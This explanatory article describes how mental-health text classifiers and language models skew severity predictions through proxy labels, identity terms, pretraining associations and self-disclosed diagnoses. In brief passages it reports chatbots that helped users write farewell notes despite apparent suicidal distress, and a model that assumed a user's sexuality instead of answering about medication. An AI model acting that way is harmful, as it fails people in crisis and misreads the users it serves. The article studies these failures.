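# Unintended bias in mental-health text classifiers: how identity terms and self-disclosure skew predictions of severity

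## What is a mental-health text classifier, and what counts as unintended bias in one?

A mental-health text classifier is a program that takes a person's writing, such as a social-media post, a message to a chatbot or a clinical note, and returns a judgement about the writer's mental state. The judgement may be a yes or no (depressed or not depressed), a severity level, or a number between 0 and 1 that someone later turns into a decision. Researchers began applying such programs to social-media posts in 2013, and over the next five years they used Twitter more often than any other site. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of the same work and can return a label without special training.

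Suppose two people describe the same three weeks of bad sleep and low mood in the same words, except that one mentions being gay. If the classifier gives that person a higher depression score, it has in effect treated that mention as a symptom. Researchers call this kind of skew unintended bias, though not every difference between groups qualifies.

### From text to label

To train a classifier, researchers collect texts, label each one, and fit a model to predict the labels from the words. The labels seldom come from a clinic. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies published between 2013 and 2018 and counted how researchers had decided who was ill. In 27 studies, people read the material and judged it (clinicians in some, computer scientists or paid crowdworkers in others). Researchers relied on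 community or network ties, such as posting in a support forum, in 25 studies, on statements like "I was diagnosed with..." in 17, and on a screening questionnaire in 14. Only one study used diagnostic codes from health records. Many studies combined two methods, so the counts overlap. Labels taken from online behaviour are called proxy labels.

The comparison group of supposedly well people was often defined even more loosely. In 23 studies it consisted of random users of the platform, and in 22 it consisted of people who had not mentioned a condition, some of whom may well have had one.

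The model receives each text as a set of numbers. These may be word counts, scores from dictionaries of emotional vocabulary, or the denser representations that neural networks compute. The studies in the review used from seven to more than 15,000 such features. Training gives weight to any feature that helps reproduce the labels, whether or not a psychiatrist would recognise it as a symptom.

Classifying text with a large language model takes fewer steps. In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025) gave five language models the same 1,200 short posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. They included six questions about suicidal thinking and behaviour in the prompt, each tied to a score, and asked for a severity from 0 to 6 with reasons. Nobody trained the models on labelled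 posts for this task, so whatever links they had between particular words and suicide came from their general training.

### Detecting, rating and responding

Most of this research has focused on detecting whether a writer has a given condition. Of the 69 papers in Chancellor and De Choudhury's review that set up a classification problem, 63 used two classes. Rating severity is a separate task, and a classifier can detect depression equally well in every group while rating one group's symptoms as worse.

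The usual measure of depression severity is the Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) tested it on 6,000 patients in *The PHQ-9*. It has nine items, one for each diagnostic criterion of depression. For each, the patient marks how often the problem has occurred over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Kroenke and colleagues chose these cut points partly because they are easy for clinicians to remember. None of the items covers the patient's identity or past diagnoses, so a text classifier that changes its severity estimate because of either is using information outside the scale.

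For suicide risk the equivalent is the Columbia scale. As *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011) sets out, it has five levels of suicidal thinking:

1. a wish to be dead
2. active but non-specific thoughts of suicide
3. thoughts that include a method
4. some intent to act
5. intent with a plan

Behaviour has its own subscale, which covers attempts, attempts broken off, and preparations. The levels help indicate how much danger a person is in. In a treatment study of 124 adolescents who had recently attempted suicide, those at the top two levels had higher odds of another attempt during the study.

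Patil and colleagues made suicidal behaviour level 6 of the same scale, and their prompt put no time limit on it. A model that follows the instructions will therefore rank a post about an attempt ten years ago above one about a plan for tonight. Of the five models tested, all now old, Anthropic's Claude did best, matching the human annotators' level on 73% of posts, and Google's Gemini did worst, at 60%. Most errors were off by one level, but even that can decide what happens next, because on the screening version of the scale a yes to the level-4 question puts a person in the high-risk group.

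Choosing a response is a third task, mainly for chatbots. For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, then scored 25 leading models against criteria the clinicians had set for each conversation. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis but only 46% of those for de-escalating it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, it still missed at least one step towards help, such as naming the specific crisis service the situation required, although most of those conversations did offer some route to a human. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence about the help a person in crisis will receive.

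Chatbots can also fail to recognise distress when the user asks for something else. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' news article on the test, *Study* (2026), reports that leading models are far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide outright, but that most were too willing to help write a farewell note or do a similar task when the user's distress should have been apparent.

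### Where such systems are in use

Public-health researchers apply classifiers to posts to track depression or suicidality in populations that clinics do not reach. Platforms use them to find users in danger. Facebook had adopted such methods for suicide prevention by the time of Chancellor and De Choudhury's review. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes language models for clinical work that help score the PHQ-9 and its counterpart for anxiety, sort forum posts by suicide risk, and summarise therapy sessions. The survey covers published research, which is a poor guide to how many clinics use such tools.

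Distress detection inside general chatbots is probably the use that affects the most people. More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) based on data from its maker, OpenAI. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of risk, including indirect ones. In May 2026 it added an optional feature, Trusted Contact, which is meant to connect a user in crisis with someone they trust.

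### Errors and what they cost

The PHQ-9 can itself serve as a simple classifier, and the original study supplies real numbers for it. Mental health professionals who had not seen the scores interviewed 580 of the patients and diagnosed major depression in 41. If a clinic flags everybody with a score of 10 or more, the patients fall out like this:

| | Flagged (10 or more) | Not flagged (below 10) | Total |
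|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| No major depression | 67 | 472 | 539 |
| Total | 103 | 477 | 580 |

The threshold is the cutoff score for flagging someone, here 10. The true positive rate is the share of ill people whom the rule flags, here 36 of 41, or 88%. The false positive rate is the share of well people whom it flags, here 67 of 539, or 12%. "Well" here includes people with a milder depressive disorder, who made up 34 of those 67. The base rate is the share of the population with the condition, here 41 of 580, or 7%.

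Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Raising it from 10 to 15 lowers the false positive rate to 5%, but also lowers the true positive rate to 68%. The share of flagged people who are ill also depends on the base rate. In the table, only 36 of the 103 flagged patients, about a third, have major depression. If a rule with the same 88% true positive rate and 12% false positive rate were applied to 10,000 people, of whom 1% were ill, it would flag 88 ill people and 1,188 well ones, so only about one flag in fifteen would be correct.

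These rates also depend on the type of interview used to make the reference diagnosis. The sleep-medicine paper *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* summarises a pooled analysis of about 44,500 participants, in which the same threshold had a true positive rate of 88% against semi-structured psychiatric interviews and between 67% and 75% against fully structured interviews.

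Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides most of this. A rule that flags nobody would be right for 539 of the 580 patients (93%), while the questionnaire is right for 508 (88%). The headline accuracy for language-based detection should therefore be read with care. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled 43 studies and found an accuracy of 80% (95% confidence interval 76% to 83%) and a true positive rate of 76%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of well people whom the classifier correctly does not flag, so flagging nobody scores only 50%. It was 71% in the 16 studies that allowed the calculation.

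For their meta-analysis, Fisher and colleagues took the best-performing model from each study, which raises the 80% figure. They also left out studies that relied only on social-media text, because many of these use the same words both to define depression and to predict it. The figure therefore applies to interviews, written answers and messages from people whose text was paired with an independent measure of depression, and it is weak evidence about classifiers for public posts.

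The two kinds of error affect people differently. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. She died by suicide. When a classifier misses suicidal thoughts that a person has mentioned nowhere else, no one else can catch the error.

A false alarm usually does less harm than a missed case, but false alarms are much more common (67 against 5 in the table). Patil and colleagues point to needless distress and escalation. Depending on what follows a flag, the person may face an unwanted welfare check or acquire a stigmatizing record of suspected mental illness. An alert sent to a relative reveals something the writer had kept private. A classifier that flags a group too readily exposes its members to more of these harms, while one that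 flags a group too rarely leaves its members without help in a crisis. The same classifier can flag one group too readily and another too rarely.

### What counts as unintended bias

The term "unintended bias" comes from work on abusive comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), working at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, found that early versions of a classifier for "toxic" remarks gave the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* points out that developers build every classifier to be biased in one respect, and a toxicity classifier is supposed to score toxic comments higher than civil ones. If its scores also vary with the gender of the people being discussed, that bias is unintended, because the developers did not ask for it.

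Unintended bias is a systematic difference in a classifier's output or errors that correlates with group identity and that the task does not require. For example, a depression classifier should score hopelessness above contentment, but it should not score immigrants above other people who describe the same symptoms.

Poor accuracy alone does not meet this definition. A classifier that misses half of the depressed writers in every group is inaccurate but not biased in this sense. A classifier with good overall accuracy can still be biased, and this case is more dangerous because the accuracy can come almost entirely from a large majority group and hide failure on a small one.

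A real difference in illness does not meet the definition of unintended bias either. Suppose that the rates from the table hold in two groups, but that 7% of one group and 14% of the other have major depression. The classifier will flag about 18% of the first group and 23% of the second. The gap comes from the illness, since ill people have the same chance of a flag in both groups, and so do well people. Confirming this in practice, though, requires knowing who is really ill. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) define unintended bias as performance that varies across groups, and they caution that the definition presupposes reliable labels, which some applications lack. Mental-health classifiers will often lack them too, given how researchers obtain labels in this field.

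Deliberate use of group membership is different from unintended bias. A health service might include age or sex in a risk formula because suicide rates differ by age and sex. That choice may be unwise, or even unlawful, but it is on the record and people can argue about it. A skew is "unintended" if it is not part of the classifier's task, even if the company knows about it and releases the product anyway.

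Dixon and colleagues also distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use, since the same bias can have opposite effects depending on how the model is used. If a website deletes every comment above a certain score, it is more likely to delete comments containing the word "gay". If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and then publish them, those comments appear sooner than others. Similarly, an inflated suicide-risk score could move a Muslim writer up the queue for a counsellor, or send an official to their home.

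It is not always obvious which parts of a post should affect a classifier's prediction. When someone writes about being bullied for being gay, the bullying is evidence of strain, and a good classifier should respond to it. The word "gay" is not evidence of strain on its own, but in real posts it appears alongside the bullying.

### How group identity gets into a text

An identity term is a word or phrase that names a social group, whether or not the writer belongs to it. "My brother is gay and I worry about him" contains the identity term "gay" but does not reveal the writer's orientation. Dixon and colleagues limited their measurements to such terms, partly because developers often have no demographic information about writers.

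An identity disclosure, such as "I'm an immigrant", identifies the writer as a member of a group. A classifier that responds only to the word "immigrant" will treat a post about an immigrant neighbour in much the same way, so a test that uses only disclosures cannot show whether the classifier is responding to the word or to the disclosure.

A diagnosis disclosure ("I was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2015") is also a statement about the writer, but it is medical history too, and its relevance depends on the task. It nearly reveals the answer when the task is to detect a disorder, but it is weak evidence of current severity, since the writer may have been well for years.

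Implicit cues, such as dialect, spelling, or mentions of a visa hearing or Friday prayers, can suggest a writer's background without naming a group. Deleting every identity term leaves these cues in place. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test of how trustworthy language models are in mental-health settings, used GPT-4 to remove both explicit demographic identifiers and implicit linguistic cues from a set of support conversations before comparing the quality of the models' replies across race, gender, age, religion and socioeconomic status.

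Dialect can also skew a prediction, even when a post contains no identity terms. If the training texts include few examples of how speakers of a dialect describe low mood, the classifier may miss their symptoms.

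## How does an identity term come to count as a sign of illness?

Many depression classifiers learn from two collections of Reddit posts. In *The Language of LGBTQ+ Minority Stress Experiences on Social Media*, Saha, Kim and colleagues (2019) rebuilt a typical set of such classifiers, labeling each post by the forum it came from. The positive examples came from support forums, such as r/depression for depression and r/SuicideWatch for suicidal thoughts. The negative examples came from 20 popular forums, such as r/AskReddit, r/movies and r/aww, which is mostly pictures of cute animals.

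These classifiers were linear. Each took 5,000 words and short phrases as features, multiplied each feature by a weight fitted in training, and added up the results. They classified 81% to 91% of new posts correctly, but the task was easier than detecting mood alone because r/depression differs from r/movies in topic as well as mood. Any word that people use more in a support forum helps to tell the two apart, whether it is "hopeless", "therapist" or "gay".

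### From two counts to a weight

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an identity term occurs in 300 of 10,000 posts from support forums and in 60 of 10,000 posts from general ones. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the term is among the positive posts, is 3% divided by 0.6%, or 5. The simplest kind of classifier adds up the logarithms of such ratios, so the term gets a weight of ln 5, about 1.6. The effect on a prediction is:

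odds of illness after reading the term = odds before × 5

In a sentence such as "I'm a gay man and I live in Leeds", the other words may be equally common in both collections, so only "gay" changes the odds of illness. On balanced training data, the odds start at 1 to 1 (50%) and rise to 5 to 1 (83%). If only 5% of writers are ill, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 5 to 19 (21%). If a post also contains a mild complaint and its other words put the probability at 20%, the identity term raises it to 56%, above a threshold of 50%.

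Neither 83% nor 21% is a sound estimate for the man in Leeds. A classifier trained on balanced data will output 83% unless someone adjusts it. The 21% estimate accounts for the base rate, but it is right only if the term separates ill people from well people as sharply as it separates one set of forums from another. If ill and well people in the new population use the term equally often, the right estimate is still the base rate of 5%.

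Overall accuracy can hide failures on small groups, and this failure actually increases it. Guessing "ill" whenever the term appears is right for 300 of the 360 posts that contain it, so giving the term weight improves the training score. The weight has little effect on writers who do not use the term, since the term's absence only moves a prediction from 50% to 49.4%.

Most classifiers fit all their weights together, so the term may end up with a weight below 1.6 if words like "bullied" and "disowned" account for the same posts. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding such associations in text classifiers, counts an attribute A as spuriously correlated with a label Y if P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), but adds that a trained model may rely on only some of these attributes. In the example, the two probabilities are 83% and 50%. The word "hopeless" would also meet this condition,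 so the formula can only produce candidates, and someone who knows the task has to decide which of them are symptoms.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem across machine learning, offers several reasons why a model would use the identity term when the symptoms are also in the text. A label identifies which collection a post belongs to but not why it belongs there. Training tends to favour features that are easy to learn or have less noise. (People describe low mood in thousands of ways, some of them ironic, whereas "gay" is one word with one spelling.) Very large models can also memorise the exceptions, here the 60 harmless posts, without learning the features that would have classified them correctly.

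### Why identity terms and distress appear together

Some of the association reflects real distress. Minority stress is the extra strain that stigma and discrimination place on members of marginalised groups. In 1995 the sociologist Ilan Meyer proposed that it arises in gay men through three processes: prejudice events such as violence or legal discrimination, the expectation of rejection (which often leads people to hide who they are), and internalised homophobia, in which people turn society's dislike on themselves. On this account, the illness comes from hostility rather than from the identity itself. Saha and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which members of sexual minorities were three times as likely as other people to report suicidality. So even a perfect sample of posts with perfect clinical labels would probably show some link between "gay" and suicidal thoughts.

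Where people seek support also adds to the link. People who expect prejudice from their family or doctor have more reason to ask for help under a pseudonym. Saha and colleagues note that most counsellors never receive training in working with LGBTQ+ clients, and that in a 2011 national survey, LGBTQ+ young people spent more time online than their peers and were more likely to have close friends there. The users of a support forum are therefore unlikely to be a representative sample of distressed people.

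What people mention once they are there also matters, and may matter most. People asking strangers for advice have to explain their circumstances, which people ranking films usually have no reason to do. This alone could produce the whole ratio in the invented example. Suppose gay people write the same share of posts in both collections, 600 of 10,000. If they mention being gay in half of their support-forum posts and a tenth of their other posts, the counts are exactly 300 and 60.

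*Navigating Shortcuts* calls a spurious correlation "world-induced" if it exists in the population and "sampling-induced" if it comes from how the data was collected. Minority stress creates a world-induced correlation between identity terms and illness, while forum choice and habits of disclosure create sampling-induced ones. Better sampling could remove only the sampling-induced part, which leaves open whether a classifier may use the rest.

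Saha and colleagues' main study shows how much the association depends on what one compares. They collected 12,645 posts from r/lgbt, written between January 2016 and May 2018, labelled 350 by hand, and found minority stress in 145 of those. They then trained a classifier on the 350. Given one post with minority stress and one without, it scored the first higher about 80% of the time. It marked 35% of the full collection as expressing minority stress.

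They then compared the wording of the marked and unmarked posts. Phrases typical of stress were personal, such as "tell mom", "im afraid" and "feel bad". General names for groups, such as "gay lesbian" and "lgbtq community", were more common in the posts without stress, many of which asked for practical advice or celebrated the community. Within r/lgbt, a group name is therefore mild evidence that the writer is not stressed, but in a dataset that contrasts posts from support forums with posts from r/movies, the same name can be evidence of illness.

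This comparison relies on the classifier's labels, and in testing about a quarter of its positive labels were wrong, so the general pattern is more reliable than the result for any single phrase. The pattern does not hold for every identity term, since "im gay" and "gay people" were frequent in posts that did express stress. The classifier's mistakes are also relevant to the difference between a term and a disclosure. Some false positives were posts about another person, including one from a writer looking for safe places for a trans friend who had suffered abuse. Others described distress the writer no longer felt.

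Developers may see nothing wrong when a model relies heavily on an identity term. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Transgender Community Sentiment Analysis from Social Media Data*, labelled 300 comments from r/asktransgender as negative, positive or neutral and trained several classifiers on them. In one, the words "trans" and "transgender" mattered most, which they described as natural. They did not report which label the words favoured, and 300 comments is a very small sample, so this is not evidence that the model treated "trans" as a sign of distress. But they also proposed using the classifier to alert friends or doctors to extreme negative sentiment, and for that use it would be very important to know which label the words favoured.

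Human labellers can also add skew. Borkan and colleagues list three possible sources of identity bias in toxicity models: who is online, the biases of the people who label, and how researchers select items for labelling. If an annotator expects trans people to be unhappy and labels ambiguous posts accordingly, a classifier trained on those labels will reproduce that expectation.

### The precedent in toxicity classifiers

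Dixon and colleagues traced the high toxicity score of "I am a gay man" to counts much like those above. Their training data consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which human raters had marked as toxic or not. Some identity terms were far more common in the toxic comments than overall, and others were not:

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it |
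|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% |

The right-hand column includes the toxic comments, so the contrast between toxic and non-toxic comments is larger than the table shows. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, "gay" appeared in only about 0.23% of the non-toxic comments, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 13.

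Dixon and colleagues' models could use context, so in principle they could have told a self-description from an insult. But the data contained too few harmless comments with the word "gay" for training to penalise a model that ignored context, so the researchers added more. The same problem arises in mental-health data, because support forums contain many posts by unhappy people who mention being gay, while r/movies has few by contented people who do.

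Detecting toxicity differs from detecting depression in other ways. In abusive comments, an identity term often comes from someone attacking the group, while in a support forum it usually comes from a member. A reader can also tell whether a comment is toxic by reading it, and "I am a gay man" plainly is not. The same sentence contains almost no information about whether the writer is depressed, so the best available estimate is a base rate, which could be the rate for the whole population or the rate for gay men. Toxicity doesn't require this choice, because a polite comment doesn't become ruder when a gay man writes it.

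### Associations inherited from pretraining

A classifier can also pick up an association that its own training posts do not contain. Developers usually build on a model that was first trained on a huge amount of general text, a stage called pretraining, and the classifier inherits associations from that text.

In older systems, the links came through word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and give similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. So a classifier that learns to give weight to "gay" will also tend to respond to "queer" and "lesbian", even if neither occurred in its training posts.

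Straw and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, looked for links between identity terms and psychiatric terms in two popular sets of embeddings, Word2Vec (built from Google News) and GloVe (built from Wikipedia, news and web pages). In one method, which completes analogies by arithmetic, they took the numbers for "depression", subtracted those for "British", added those for "Irish", and looked for the nearest word, which was "alcoholism". The same procedure with "White" and "Black" gave "undergone electroshock therapy". In GloVe, "suicide" and "paranoia" lay towards "homosexual" and away from "heterosexual" in all three embedding sizes they tried.

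The researchers did not test for statistical significance, and some of the results are probably noise. Every word has a nearest diagnosis, even if the similarity between them is low. For "woman" it was alcoholism, with a similarity of 0.10 on a scale where 1 means the same position. "Cisgender" was slightly closer to substance abuse (0.22) than "queer" was (0.20), which is not what one would expect from a stereotype. One of the results on gender and violence did not hold up in the larger versions of GloVe.

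Of the eight racial terms Straw and Callison-Burch compared, "African American" lay closest to "suicide" in the embedding and "Hispanic" closest to "healthy". Yet, as Public Health Post's *Implicit Computer Bias* points out, Black and Hispanic Americans have very similar suicide rates. If the result is more than noise, distances in the embedding do not simply reflect rates of illness. Straw and Callison-Burch measured distances between words and did not test any predictions about people, so their result does not support the commentary's further claim that the model would be more likely to predict that a Black person is suicidal. They also found that only two of 52 papers on language processing in mental health had looked for this kind of bias.

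Masked language models, the next generation, are trained to fill in blanks, so researchers can study their associations by looking at the words they predict. In *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*, Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022) blanked out the subject of sentences about having a psychiatric diagnosis, looking for a therapist or taking medication. RoBERTa, a widely used masked model, assigned a total probability of 32% to female words and 19% to male words. This 13-point gap fell to 4 points for conditions such as diabetes and stroke, so most of it was specific to mental health.

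More women than men receive psychiatric diagnoses, so RoBERTa was partly reproducing a real pattern in the records. Lin and colleagues argue that the records are misleading because men seek help less often and clinicians underdiagnose them. A classifier that learns this pattern could then miss illness in men, an error in the opposite direction from the one in the forum example.

Further pretraining on mental-health forums had mixed effects. In MentalRoBERTa, a version trained this way, the gap between female and male words shrank to 5 points, perhaps partly because the model often filled the blank with "OP", Reddit's shorthand for the person who started the thread. But MentalRoBERTa also linked anger, blame and pity more strongly with women who have a mental illness than with men who do. Lin and colleagues caution that these results don't measure how a finished classifier treats real people.

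These models are now old, but newer ones show similar associations. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, tested 16 open models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They measured the probability each model gave to 110 illnesses as endings to "The person who is nonbinary has", and compared it with the probability for the same sentence about a man. The models consistently associated "transgender", "nonbinary" and similar terms more strongly with mental illnesses than with physical ones. For "a woman" this was true of GPT-2 and RoBERTa but not of T5, Llama or Mixtral. Hafner and colleagues did not compare the associations with clinical data, so they cannot tell how much of the link to mental illness is exaggerated. Some of the associations are obviously spurious, though, such as the lower probability Mixtral gave to parasitic worms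 for trans and nonbinary people.

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, report that survey questions elicit more negative stereotypes of these groups from both language models and people. They also found these stereotypes in stories the models wrote.

The most direct evidence on severity comes from *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026), in which four inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) answered the PHQ-8 as people of 120 demographic types. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts, and is scored from 0 to 24. For every group with US survey data, the models' average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. Half of the simulated people were transgender, and including them raised the averages for race and income groups by a further 1.2 to 1.8 points, which implies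 that transgender personas scored about 2.4 to 3.6 points higher than cisgender ones. No federal survey provides a benchmark for transgender adults, so it is impossible to say how much of that gap overstates the real difference.

Race followed a different pattern. In the survey data, Black adults score slightly higher than white adults on average (3.24 against 2.91), but among the cisgender personas, the white ones scored slightly higher (7.15 against 7.01). Pretraining can evidently blur or reverse a real difference as well as inflate one. Keough's prompt told the models to answer according to the statistics for each demographic group, so the experiment shows which associations the models have learned, but not whether they apply them when rating someone's post.

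### Why deleting the words does not delete the signal

Deleting identity terms before the classifier processes the text leaves in other phrases that can signal identity. In Saha and colleagues' data, phrases on r/lgbt such as "tell mom" and "telling people" often refer to coming out, although they name no group. If developers blank out "gay" and then train a classifier on the remaining text, it will give more weight to the phrases that usually accompany the word.

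Research on clinical notes gives a rough idea of how much error can remain after a misleading term is deleted. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) examines language models that wrongly infer drug use from mentions of alcohol or smoking. In cases that involved alcohol, Llama-70B's false positive rate for drug use was 66%, and it was still 55% after the researchers removed the mentions of alcohol. For a smaller model trained specifically for the task, the rate fell from 32% to 27%. Most of the errors remained in both models, though some of them may have had nothing to do with alcohol. Alcohol use is also not an identity, so the effect of deleting identity terms could differ.

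Large language models can also represent a group internally when the text does not name it. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that when OLMo-7B, a small open model, processes the word "prostate", some of its internal values encode that the patient is male. When the researchers copied these values into a request for a case description of another disease and amplified them, every patient described was a man. The same values changed "she" to "he" in sentences about nurses and secretaries.

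Ahsan and colleagues then used this technique to test predictions of depression. They took hospital notes on 1,000 women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with neutral ones, and prompted the model to predict, yes or no, whether each patient was at risk of depression. For the same notes, inserting the internal values for "female" produced a yes 3.5 percentage points more often than inserting those for "male". In a parallel test, the values for "Black" produced a yes 8.25 points more often than those for "white", though this figure varied widely with the phrasing of the question.

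Because the researchers inserted the group themselves, the experiment cannot show how often the model would infer it unaided. But Ahsan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models can identify a patient's race from clinical notes stripped of every explicit mention of it. A model could also infer the group from dialect. Hafner and colleagues describe research in which efforts to reduce openly racist stereotypes in language models succeeded but worsened the models' prejudice against dialect.

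A model can also infer an identity that the text does not support. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior* (2026) reports that a person asked a chat model about hearing voices and medication, without mentioning sexuality. The model assumed a sexual identity and wrote about that instead of answering the question. This happened in only one of 50 replies, but deleting identity terms could not have prevented it, because the message did not contain any.

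## How do self-disclosed diagnoses distort what a classifier learns?

A sentence such as "I was diagnosed with depression" can skew a classifier at two points. Researchers use such sentences to decide whom to label as ill in the training data. Later, the same sentence may appear in a post that the classifier scores.

### Turning a statement into a label

Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) built *SMHD*, a large dataset of this kind, from Reddit posts written between 2006 and 2017. They searched for a diagnosis phrase, such as "I was officially diagnosed with", within 40 characters of the name of one of nine conditions, including misspellings and slang names. They dropped anyone who also wrote something like "I was never clinically diagnosed". They labeled each remaining user with the condition, and the label covered everything that person had posted over the 12 years.

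When Cohan and colleagues read 900 of the posts matched by the search, an average of 95.8% did report the diagnosis in question. A typical error was counting "My doctor diagnosed me with depression, and I also have an anxiety problem" as an anxiety diagnosis. But this figure measures only whether people claimed a diagnosis. The claim may be untrue or out of date, and it doesn't show how severe the illness was when the person wrote any particular post.

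Cohan and colleagues chose their control users, who stand for people without a condition, more carefully than most. Each control user had posted in at least one of the same forums as their matched diagnosed user and had written between half and twice as many posts. This prevents a crude contrast, such as r/depression against r/movies. The researchers also deleted both groups' posts in mental-health forums, along with any post containing the name of a condition or a phrase such as "suffering from". A classifier trained on the remaining posts has to recognise depression from what people write about other subjects, such as politics or films.

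That is hard to do. The best all-round classifier found 45% of the users with depression, and a third of the users it flagged were controls. The forum-trained classifiers described earlier got 81% to 91% of posts right. The two results are not directly comparable, since one is for users and the other for posts, but the gap suggests that the classifiers in the easier task relied heavily on topic.

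### What still gives the answer away

Deleting posts about mental health still leaves clues to which users disclosed a diagnosis. Cohan and colleagues excluded any control user who had ever used a mental-health term, because diagnosed users wrote words like "depressed" more often in almost every forum, including r/politics. But many healthy people mention depression at some point, so the dataset compares people who talk about mental health with people who never do. Deleting the posts on that subject does not change who is in each group. The diagnosed users also wrote longer posts, averaging about 45 words against 26 for the controls. Cohan and colleagues suggest cutting posts to a fixed length to remove this clue.

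Other datasets leave in much more. In eRisk2017, a Reddit dataset of 137 depressed users and 755 controls, the creators removed only the post containing the disclosure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, trained a neural network on it and examined which of a user's 16 selected posts most influenced the prediction. In their example, a post about taking antidepressants for the first time, which named the drug citalopram, received a weight of 0.20, compared with about 0.06 if all the posts had been weighted equally. Taking an antidepressant is good evidence that a doctor has diagnosed something, but it reveals little about how the person feels now.

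A classifier can also learn users' forum habits. Zhang and colleagues also used a dataset in which the depressed users had started a thread in r/depression and the controls had started one in r/AskReddit. Its creators removed all posts in mental-health forums, but a simple word-based classifier still relied on "askreddit" and "redditors" to recognise the controls.

To see how much such clues matter, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen ill person above a randomly chosen well one. Guessing gives 0.5. The word-based classifier trained on the r/AskReddit data reached 0.83 on eRisk2017 but only 0.52 on RSDD, a forerunner of SMHD with controls from similar forums and no posts containing depression terms. All three datasets come from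 Reddit and are supposed to capture the same illness. (Models that first selected posts resembling symptoms held up better, at 0.72 to 0.75.)

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, found that depression classifiers also lost a substantial part of their performance when moved from one social media platform to another. They identified several confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate how well such classifiers work.

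Some of these factors are hard to foresee. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) examined a 2015 Twitter dataset and found unusually many fan accounts for Harry Styles and Demi Lovato among the depressed users, and unusually many daily horoscopes among the controls. The fan accounts were probably included because fans were discussing the mental health of young celebrities. A classifier can exploit patterns like these as long as it is tested on data collected the same way.

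### What happened when the models met patients

The most direct test of proxy labels comes from Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*. They trained three classifiers to recognise schizophrenia on Twitter, each with a different kind of proxy label:

- 861 followers of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers, all of whom counted as ill
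- 412 users who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis of schizophrenia
- 153 users whose tweeted diagnosis two psychiatrists had judged genuine after reading it with the ten posts before and after

The controls were Twitter users who had not mentioned schizophrenia, matched on features such as number of posts and followers. Each of the three methods followed an earlier published study, and some of the same researchers had carried out the earlier study in which psychiatrists checked the disclosures.

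For comparison, Ernala and colleagues recruited 88 patients aged 15 to 35 from psychiatric departments. Clinicians had used structured interviews to diagnose them with schizophrenia or a similar disorder. The patients and 55 healthy volunteers who had gone through psychiatric screening shared their Facebook or Twitter archives. The researchers trained a fourth classifier on data from 80% of these people and tested all four on the remaining 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers.

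| Source of the training labels | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on the patient test | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Stating a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Stating a diagnosis, checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
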